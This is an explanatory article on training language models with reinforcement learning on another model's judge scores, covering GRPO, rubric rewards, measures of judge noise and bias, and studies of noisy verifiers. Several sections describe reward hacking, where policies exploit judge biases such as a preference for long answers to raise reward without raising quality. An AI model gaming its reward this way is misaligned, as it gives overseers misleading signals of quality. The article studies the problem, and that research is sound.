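# Language-model judge scores as reinforcement-learning rewards: noise, rating scales and tolerance to rater bias

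## How does a language model's rating become a training reward?

A language model can be trained by reinforcement learning on another language model's ratings. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, and a second model, the judge, scores each one. A training algorithm uses these scores as rewards, adjusting the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. Over hundreds of such steps, the policy shifts towards whatever earns high scores.

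Developers use a language-model judge where they cannot check an answer mechanically. A short script can compare an arithmetic result with a known answer or run tests on a computer program, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A medical explanation or a short story has no such test. The older solution is to have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model, a network that outputs one number per answer, to reproduce their comparisons. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues present the language-model judge as another source of reward alongside these. The judge can work without a known answer or human comparisons, and developers can change its grading criteria by editing its instructions.

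The designer wants answers that are accurate, safe and readable. An answer's true quality is how well it meets these aims. The judge score measures that quality with some error, and the training algorithm has no other information about it.

### One training step

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on roughly 20,000 medical prompts. The model being trained is called the policy. One prompt describes a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. In a single training step, the policy writes a group of 16 answers to this prompt. The answers differ because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the policy's probabilities.

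Each answer then goes to the judge, here OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, in a separate prompt. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the question and the answer and asks for an overall rating from 1 to 10, returned as a single integer in a fixed format that a program can read. This integer is the judge score. The program rescales it to between 0 and 1 to produce the reward. Score and reward are separate terms because a developer may do more than rescale the score, such as averaging several scores or subtracting a penalty for length.

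A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since the question may have been easy or hard. The algorithm therefore compares each answer with its siblings. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does this with very little machinery. Its predecessor, PPO, typically trains an additional network about as large as the policy to predict what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

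A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If a judge scores a group of eight answers 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the mean is 7. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4, so the standard deviation is the square root of 4/8, or 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −1.41 to the two answers with a 6, 0 to the four with a 7, and +1.41 to the two with an 8. (Dividing the sum of squares by seven instead of eight, the usual convention for a sample, would give ±1.32.) Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 beforehand would not change these advantages, because the subtraction and division undo it.

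The update raises the probability of every token in the answers that scored 8 and lowers the probability of every token in those that scored 6. A clipping rule limits how far a token's probability can usefully move before the policy writes new answers. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the probabilities of a correct dose and a clumsy sentence in the same answer are pushed up or down together. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a main weakness of judge-based rewards and try to divide the reward among tokens.

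Only score differences within a group affect the policy update. If all eight answers score 7, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no reward signal. The division also makes updates about the same size whether a group's scores span two points or six. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option to turn the division off.

### Why a reference model stays in the loop

Many versions of the algorithm add a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise becomes

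average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference model would, and β sets the price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate for a single token: β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference gave 0.3, the difference is 0.69, and at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* the charge is about 0.028. That is small for one token but adds up over a long answer written in a style foreign to the reference. (GRPO itself uses a slightly different estimate, which is never negative, and puts the charge in the loss instead of the reward.)

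Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) explain in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the penalty helps keep the policy from producing language that earns high reward but is poor or unnatural. This problem is called reward hacking, in which training raises the reward while true quality stalls or falls.

The KL penalty may not protect well against a judge's errors. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1, using a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B judge that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. When a stronger judge evaluated the policies, they all showed much the same reward hacking as a policy trained without the penalty. The runs covered only one pairing of judge and policy, but a wide range of β. Some software now omits the penalty by default. According to the *grpo trainer* page for Hugging Face's training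 library, the default β is 0 and the program loads no reference model.

### From AI preferences to direct scores

The practice began with comparisons instead of scores. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a language model read pairs of responses to harmful prompts and pick the better one according to a short list of written principles. They trained a preference model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The preference model then supplied the reward during reinforcement learning, and the language model that had made the choices was no longer used to judge responses. They called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

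Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared this route with a more direct one. A reward model learns from answers that the initial policy wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those examples, and the reward model goes "stale". In direct scoring there is no reward model: the judge rates every new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs. Lee and colleagues did not read off a single integer. They took the probability P(i) that the judge assigned to each possible score i and computed the expected score,

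s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10),

which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 thus gives 7.5.

When the same small model served as judge for both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, human annotators preferred the directly scored policy to the one trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for summary length. This advantage is modest and comes from one task. Direct scoring also requires a judge call for every answer at every step, whereas a reward model needs the judge only once, before reinforcement learning begins.

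A reward model trained on the judge's labels normally returns the same number for the same text every time, so any randomness in those labels has either averaged out during training or become a fixed error. A judge that instead samples a new verdict for each answer adds new randomness to every update.

Whitehouse and colleagues also describe direct scoring in which the judge compares two or more answers to a prompt and scores them together. For open-ended tasks, much recent work has focused on telling the judge what to look for.

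### Rubrics as rewards

A request for a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't define what a 7 means. Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, gave the judge a rubric written for each prompt. The rubric for the man with acidosis has seven criteria. Two are essential and require the answer to apply the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. Three are important, including the reason for correcting only part of the deficit at first. One is optional and covers what the patient's base deficit indicates, and one covers a pitfall, the danger of overcorrection.

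In what they call explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria, and phrased the pitfalls so that avoiding one earns the credit. The weights for this rubric total 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the dose but leaves out one important explanation and the optional remark gets the same score, though a doctor would be unlikely to consider the two equally good. The weights cause this error, even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

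In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10, without using fixed weights. This version did best overall. It brought relative gains over training on a rating given without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Some of the HealthBench gain may come from fitting one particular grader, because gpt-4o-mini was used both as the judge in training and to grade the benchmark. This concern largely doesn't apply to GPQA-Diamond, because its questions are multiple-choice.

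Rubric rewards have since spread to tasks without checkable answers and are also used to supplement checkable rewards, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) documents. Implementations vary. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the judge separately for each criterion and divide the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights only. This formula allows negative weights, so an answer that commits a listed fault can lose reward it earned on other criteria.

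### Quality, bias and noise

Whatever the prompt and the formula, one can split a judge score into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

judge score = true quality + bias + random noise.

Bias is an error that recurs whenever the judge scores the same kind of answer. Random noise is variation that the answer does not determine, such as a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next for identical text. The sum is a simplification, partly because scales have ends. A judge that scores three points too high on a scale that ends at 10 would give a 10 to both an answer worth 7 and an answer worth 8. The sum still helps show that errors of the same size can have quite different consequences.

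Suppose the eight earlier scores were exactly right, and call the answers A to H. The table shows each answer's GRPO advantage when the judge is accurate and when it makes each of three kinds of error.

| Answer | True quality | Accurate judge | 1 point added to every answer | 2 points added to long answers (E and F) | Noise: A scores 8, H scores 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.34 | +1.41 |
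| B | 6 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 0 | 0 | +1.34 | 0 |
| F | 7 | 0 | 0 | +1.34 | 0 |
| G | 8 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.45 | +1.41 |
| H | 8 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.45 | −1.41 |

If the judge scores every response one point too high, the group's mean also rises by one point. Each response's difference from the mean stays the same, so the policy receives the same update. The bias would still matter to someone using the scores to report how good the policy is, because the reported score would be one point too high.

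A bias that depends on a feature of the answer is far more serious. Two middling answers now get the strongest upward push because they are long, and the push for the best answers shrinks by two thirds. The bias favours long answers in the same way on later prompts, so the policy learns to write at length. Over time, this produces what Wang and colleagues call reward hacking, in which the average bias term grows while average true quality stays flat or falls.

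Training on a real judge's scores can make a policy's answers much longer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter policy under five different judges with the same rubrics. After training under gpt-oss-120b, 97% of its answers to a set of medical prompts reached a 4,000-character limit, against about 4% before training. Much of the extra text seems to have earned reward without adding quality. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to training under another of the judges, gpt-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the test score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. The comparison is not quite clean, because the test cut long answers short, which counts against them.

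Random noise can do as much damage to a single update as bias does. In the last column, a poor answer gets the full push upwards and a good one the full push downwards. Unlike bias, though, noise doesn't reliably reward any particular way of writing. It raises the scores of different answers at the next prompt, and over many prompts these errors largely cancel, although they waste training steps. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers two small OpenAI judges, noise made up 44.7% of the variance in scores.

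A judge with low noise can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents judges that reproduce their verdicts almost perfectly between runs but strongly favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Averaging ten scores of the same answer would make such a judge look better without reducing its bias.

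## How noisy are judge scores, and how is the noise measured?

The direct way to measure a judge's random noise is to give it the same response several times under identical settings and see how much the scores vary. The table shows invented scores for four responses to one prompt, with three separate calls to the same judge.

| Response | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Mean | Variance between calls |
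|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| R | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| S | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The variance is the sum of squared distances from the response's mean, divided by the number of calls minus one.

No response gets the same score twice, so exact agreement between calls is zero. That is a harsh verdict on this judge, which puts S in the top two and P in the bottom two every time. Exact agreement makes more sense for verdicts with few categories, such as yes or no on a rubric criterion, but there it can flatter the judge. Suppose a judge answers yes for 90% of responses on each of two calls, and the two verdicts match for 84% of responses. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with that many yeses would already match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

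κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Researchers also compute kappa between different judges, which measures more than noise. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six models judged whether cited sources were relevant to a claim and whether they supported it. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.62 for relevance and 0.67 for support. Some of the disagreement may be randomness within each model, but some is a lasting difference in how the models read the criteria, which re-scoring with a single judge would not reveal. Many disagreements about relevance involved sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim, a case the criterion did not clearly cover.

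### Do repeated scorings rank the responses the same way?

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so the order of the responses matters more than their exact scores. Kendall's W measures how consistently repeated scorings produce the same order. Each of m calls ranks the n responses, and each response's ranks are added up. If D is the sum of squared distances between these totals and their average, then

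W = 12D / (m²(n³ − n)).

In the table, with rank 1 for the lowest score, the totals are 4 for P, 6 for Q, 9 for R and 11 for S. Their average is 7.5, D is 29, and W is 12 × 29 / (9 × 60), or 0.64. A judge that always produced the same order would get a W of 1. Random orderings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three calls and 0.06 for sixteen, so values of W from different numbers of calls are not directly comparable.

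Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) made this measurement on a real judge in *ODRPO*. They took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions, and had Qwen2.5-7B write eight responses to each. Qwen3-30B-A3B then scored every response 16 times from 1 to 10, at temperature 1, which leaves the model's sampling probabilities unaltered. The median W was 0.614, and a long tail of prompts fell well below that. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, which is far above the measured median.

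With 16 calls, a W of 0.614 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.59 between pairs of calls. The conversion is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of calls, and it gives 0.47 for the invented table. Patel and colleagues don't report how often two responses swap places. If the scores followed bell curves without ties, this correlation of 0.59 would mean that roughly three pairs in ten change order from one call to the next. Ties are common on a ten-point scale and would make outright reversals somewhat rarer.

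Individual scores could vary much more. The standard deviation for a single response reached about 4.5, close to the maximum possible on a scale from 1 to 10, which occurs when half the calls return 1 and the other half return 10. This was the most extreme of 8,000 responses, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

W can also be low because the eight responses are about equally good, in which case even a careful judge will order them differently each time. This probably contributed here, because the average scores varied more from prompt to prompt than between responses to the same prompt. Inconsistent ordering of similar responses would be tolerable when comparing two very different models. It is a bigger problem in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation scales small differences up to the size of large ones, whether they come from quality or from noise. Patel and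 colleagues use the measurement to motivate a different update rule, which splits each score into a series of pass/fail thresholds.

### Signal against noise

A more informative measure compares the stable differences between responses with the noise in a single score. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use such a ratio in *Thomson* to screen judge rewards before training. Thomson is a family of models that Thomson Reuters developed from open Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. Most of the rewards used to train them come from judges.

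The screen starts from a fixed sample of prompts, each with several responses, and scores every response several times. The judge noise, σ²_judge, is the average variance between calls, which is 1 in the invented table. Training will call the judge only once per response, so Chen and colleagues next work out how much a group's scores would vary if each response kept just one of its recorded scores, picked at random. This quantity, σ²_adv, contains both real differences and noise. Dividing by the noise and subtracting 1 leaves the signal:

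SNR² = σ²_adv / σ²_judge − 1.

In the table, the variance of the four mean scores is 1.67. Picking one of the three recorded scores adds another 0.67 on average, which makes σ²_adv 2.33. SNR² is therefore 1.33, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.15. Stable differences between the responses account for 57% of the variance in single-call scores, and the other 43% is noise. Dividing the variance of the means by the noise variance would overstate SNR² as 1.67, because a mean of three calls still contains some noise.

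A ratio of 0 means that the scores don't depend on which response the judge is reading, and a ratio near 1 means that signal and noise are about equal. Chen and colleagues describe the screen without giving a numerical cutoff or values for particular rewards. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, states that noise dominates and learning becomes unreliable below 1. However, the arithmetic doesn't imply an abrupt change at 1. Training averages its updates over many groups, so a weak but consistent signal can still accumulate.

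Chen and colleagues applied the screen whenever they changed the judge model, its prompt, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria per call. They found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would later rise in training. This evidence is useful but limited, because a reward can rise without the answers getting better. The formula counts any stable preference as signal, including a preference for long answers. They sensibly used the ratio to reject noisy configurations and did not try to maximise it. They also allowed for noise when they built pairs of good and bad answers for an earlier training stage, dropping any pair whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10.

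Low noise doesn't help if the judge doesn't distinguish between responses. A judge that gives every response an 8 is perfectly repeatable, but its scores cannot rank a group, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* therefore also counts ties, which re-scoring alone would miss. In a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

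### Repeatable and wrong

A developer can remove nearly all visible noise without making the judge more accurate, by turning random errors into fixed ones. With greedy decoding, the judge always returns its most probable verdict. *Learning to Present* instead stores each score and reuses it whenever the same text comes back.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) illustrates how large fixed errors can be. Its judges accept an answer when the probability they assign to the word "Yes" exceeds a threshold, so the verdict involves no random draw. At the default threshold, the judges rewarded between 18% and 55% of wrong answers. Calling them again on the same answers would mostly have repeated these errors.

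Averaging several calls has the same limitation. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared a patent attorney's scores for draft patents on five qualities with the average of five judge calls. The overall correlation was 0.717. For the strength of the patent claims it was only 0.103, even though the judge's scores were close to the attorney's on average, as would be expected if the drafts barely differed on that quality. For figures and disclosure, the judge's ranking was closer to the attorney's, but its scores were higher than the attorney's. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO would remove a uniform excess but would not correct a failure to recognise stronger claims. These comparisons rest on one attorney, whose own scores may also vary.

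Switching to a different judge can expose errors that repeated scoring by the same judge does not. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), the first judge favoured a new kind of spoken assistant, but a second judge from another model family reversed the result for all seven models tested. The two judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.07, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. A follow-up test suggests that the original judge had been rewarding the assistants' written reasoning, which a listener would never hear. Deleting that reasoning removed most of the advantage under the original judge for six of the seven models.

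Even a panel of judges protects against errors less than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, cites a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. Checking whether scores are correct requires an outside standard, such as experts or known answers. Chen and colleagues therefore separately require agreement with human experts and use the signal-to-noise screen only as an inexpensive first filter.

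### A judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it reads

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of responses, but training keeps producing new ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined how much it matters which model wrote an answer. They used 15 models both to solve problems, including 2,347 in mathematics, and to check solutions. The checker reasoned about each solution without seeing a reference answer, then declared it correct or incorrect.

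The key measure is the true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. Qwen2.5-72B had a true-negative rate of 0.68 on mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 on solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so it accepted about a third of the weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger model's. Zhou and colleagues kept the comparison fair by using only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer. The checkers ran with greedy decoding, so re-scoring would not have exposed these errors.

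The kind of mistake seems to explain this. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks tidy but the result is wrong. Checkers also had trouble recognising correct answers to difficult problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare, and in the hard set 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the checker's own solution.

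The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 is only indirect evidence of what happens during a training run, because Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, and the gap between these two is larger than most runs would close. More direct evidence comes from a medical training experiment, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, in which a real judge scored rubric criteria. As training went on, the policy's answers earned credit for criteria they had previously missed. Under a weak judge, the share of this new credit that was undeserved grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a stronger judge. Measuring the weak judge's accuracy only at the start would therefore have understated how much of the later credit was undeserved.

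Errors also cluster within groups, which an average error rate doesn't show. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt. The figure comes from rule-based checkers, and the shared difficulty of a prompt may explain part of it, so it is only a reason to suspect similar clustering in language-model judges. An error rate of 10% could mean an occasional mistake in most groups, or wrong verdicts on every response to a tenth of the prompts. If the checker rejects every response to a prompt, including the correct ones, the rewards are all equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Clustering also makes estimates of the error rate less precise. At a correlation of 0.53, 8,000 verdicts on 1,000 groups of eight estimate the average error rate about as precisely as 1,700 independent verdicts would.

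## What does random noise in the score do to the trained model?

The simplest case is a judge that only passes or fails each response, for a reward of 1 or 0. It passes a wrong response with probability p, the false-positive rate, and fails a correct response with probability n, the false-negative rate. A wrong response therefore earns p on average and a correct one earns 1 − n. If r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a single line covers both:

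expected reward = p + (1 − p − n) · r*.

Every response gets the p, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The true verdict survives, multiplied by

J = 1 − p − n.

Youden's index, J, is the judge's pass rate on correct responses minus its pass rate on wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that passes both equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong responses more often. The derivation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. If they also depend on something the policy can learn to produce, such as a stock phrase, J no longer describes the training signal.

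Suppose p is 0.2, n is 0.1, and half of the responses to a prompt are correct. The judge passes 90% of the correct responses and 20% of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.55. A correct response earns 0.35 more than this on average. With a perfect judge, it would earn 0.5 more than the average. The ratio of 0.35 to 0.5 is 0.7, which equals J.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which noise changes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) derives the full shrinkage factor as J · σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true verdicts and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. In the example these are 0.5 and 0.497, so the factor stays at 0.70. The same judge gives a weaker signal on hard prompts. If only a tenth of the responses are correct, the factor drops to 0.47, because wrongly passed responses then supply most of the variance.

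### Graded scores

For a score from 1 to 10, suppose that the judge adds random noise to the true quality, with an average of zero and the same variance for every response. The noise doesn't change how far a response stands from the group's mean on average, but it does spread the scores out. If S is the variance of true quality within the group and N the variance of the noise, GRPO divides by √(S + N) where it would otherwise divide by √S. The average response to true quality shrinks by

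√(S / (S + N)).

When signal and noise have equal variance, the shrinkage factor is √0.5, or about 0.71. Patel and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.59 for a real judge. If that approximates the signal's share of the variance, the factor is roughly 0.77.

The formula is an approximation for large groups. In a group of eight, noise that raises one score also raises the standard deviation that divides it, and the standard deviation varies a good deal from group to group. The approximation is also worse at the ends of the scale, where, for example, noise can only lower the score of a response worth 10.

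Both shrinkage factors equal the correlation between the reward and true quality among the responses to one prompt. GRPO fixes the overall spread of the advantages, so any part of that spread that doesn't follow quality is noise. At a correlation of 0.71, half the variance in the advantages is noise, and training needs about twice as many groups to estimate the average update with the same relative precision.

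### Slower learning or a worse model?

Would a policy trained on noisy rewards catch up if training ran for longer? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that it would, provided J is above 0. They follow w, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In their simplest model of GRPO, with learning rate η, it changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · w²(1 − w)².

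Everything here except J is positive while w is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out; if it is zero, the average update is zero and the policy drifts; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed, hence the paper's slogan that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but their analysis suggests that the slowdown is greater late in training. With a perfect judge, the remaining error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, so each halving of the error multiplies the total training time by about 1.4. If the judge gives any false negatives, the error falls only in inverse proportion to training time, and each halving doubles the total.

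Most tests of these predictions inject errors into a reliable automatic checker, so researchers can set p and n exactly. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped unit-test verdicts separately for each response. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts in the same way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy, measured without noise, after training in both experiments.

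| J during training | Qwen2.5-3B, Python (Rad and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (El Mansouri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.8 | – | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | – | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 14.6% or 16.0% | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | – | 48.4% | 35.0% |
| 0 | 13.4% | – | – |
| −0.1 | 0.2% | – | – |

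Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the Python problems before training, so the results match the predicted boundary at J = 0. However, the collapse just below that boundary is much larger than the equation suggests. At J = −0.1, the policy should get worse much more slowly than it improves at J = 0.3, yet it lost nearly all its ability, while the runs at 0.3 gained two or three percentage points. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the effective J further.

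The prediction about the endpoint remains untested. Every noisy run finished below the clean one, but in the Python experiment accuracy was still rising wherever J was positive. Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to show where it would end up.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed KL penalty, noisy rewards lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty's pull toward the reference model, so the two balance at a worse point. *Rate or Fate?* contains the same result. The claim that noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy therefore applies to training without a penalty.

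How much this reduces accuracy depends on β, the penalty's strength. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and the judge's p and n are both 0.25, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a final accuracy of about 65% at a β of 0.5, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect judge. At the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, both judges give nearly 100%. The formula assumes that every update fully solves its optimisation problem, which doesn't happen in real training. Still, a penalty of ordinary strength seems unlikely to explain losses of 10 or 20 points, and unfinished training is a more likely explanation.

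### Does more computation close the gap?

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for an inaccurate checker. It trains Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, again with injected errors, and increases the number of responses per prompt. The extra responses do not close the gap with error-free training, and their benefit diminishes sharply as more are added.

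This is useful to know before increasing the group size, but it is weak evidence against "rate, not fate". Larger groups make each update more precise but don't undo the shrinkage, since neither J nor σ/σ̃ depends on group size. According to the equation, more update steps would close the gap. Rad and colleagues did give a reason to run this test, since they list extra responses alongside extra steps as ways to speed up learning.

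The two papers also differ on which errors are more harmful. At a J of 0.3, the Python policy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. On GSM8K, false negatives did more harm. The shrinkage formula may explain the difference. False positives can only affect wrong responses, so they add more variance when most responses are wrong, and false negatives add more when most are correct. At these error rates, the formula puts the crossover at 50% accuracy. The Python policy never got past 21%, whereas models of about a billion parameters can get well over half of GSM8K right. If so, the more harmful error would change as the policy improves, though neither paper tests this directly.

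### Flipping a group or flipping a response

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for tolerance to noise. The experiments used PPO and inverted the rewards for a random share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with 40% of questions inverted, compared with 75.9% with no rewards inverted. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing.

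A loss of four points at a J of 0.2 looks mild compared with the table above. One reason may be the low starting point. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores under 5% is probably failing to format its answers as expected, and training can correct that quickly even with a weak signal. The other reason is that Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for whole questions.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different patterns of flipping. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In one condition, they inverted every test result for an entire group with a given probability, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. Accuracy late in training stayed within one point of the clean run up to a flip rate of 20% and fell by two points at 30%. These differences are smaller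 than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping individual responses or individual test results was more harmful than inverting whole groups. With 10% individual flips, the best score during training was 3.0 to 4.6 points below the clean run's for Qwen3-8B and a second model, GLM4-9B. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered Qwen3-8B's best score by about one point. Each individual-flip setting had only one or two runs, but the effect was in the same direction in both models.

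J is 0.8 in all of these conditions, so the average reward cannot explain the difference. Inverting every verdict in a group flips the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability f, the average update is 1 − 2f times the clean one, and a group whose responses are all equally good still produces no update. Flipping verdicts individually creates false differences between equally good responses. In a group of eight correct responses, a 10% flip rate leaves all eight verdicts intact only 43% of the time. If one response is mistakenly failed, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. These false updates cancel on average, but each one still moves the policy at random.

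A judge that samples a verdict for each response separately makes errors much more like the individual flips. The reassuring figures for 20% or 40% noise therefore come from the pattern that least resembles a judge's random noise. (They may be a better guide to errors shared by a whole group, such as those on an unusually hard prompt.)

Plesner and colleagues point out another reason training may appear to tolerate noise. Their reward included a penalty of 0.25 for omitting a code block, and they never corrupted this penalty. The policy could therefore learn to finish its answers properly even when the test results carried no information. They cannot separate this effect from improvement in coding.

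### Why the same noise hurts some models more

Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slow learning, not collapse. But its equation describes only the average update, not the random variation around it. A model that seldom answers correctly gives GRPO or PPO few good responses to reinforce, and several wrong verdicts in a row can make them rarer still. Once correct answers have practically vanished from the policy's samples, no reward can bring them back. This plausibly explains the collapse, but nobody has demonstrated it for this run.

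Other comparisons also suggest that the effect of noisy rewards depends on what the model can do before training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B kept a reasonable score in mathematics when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful from them. Both models improved even with random rewards on two logic tasks that suited them, but neither did on harder logic tasks. The model's fit with the task therefore seems to matter more than the model family.

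*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaces correct answer keys with the wrong answer the model gives most often. Llama models trained on these keys earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems, which suggests they had memorised the wrong answers. Qwen models still generalised when nearly all the keys were corrupted.

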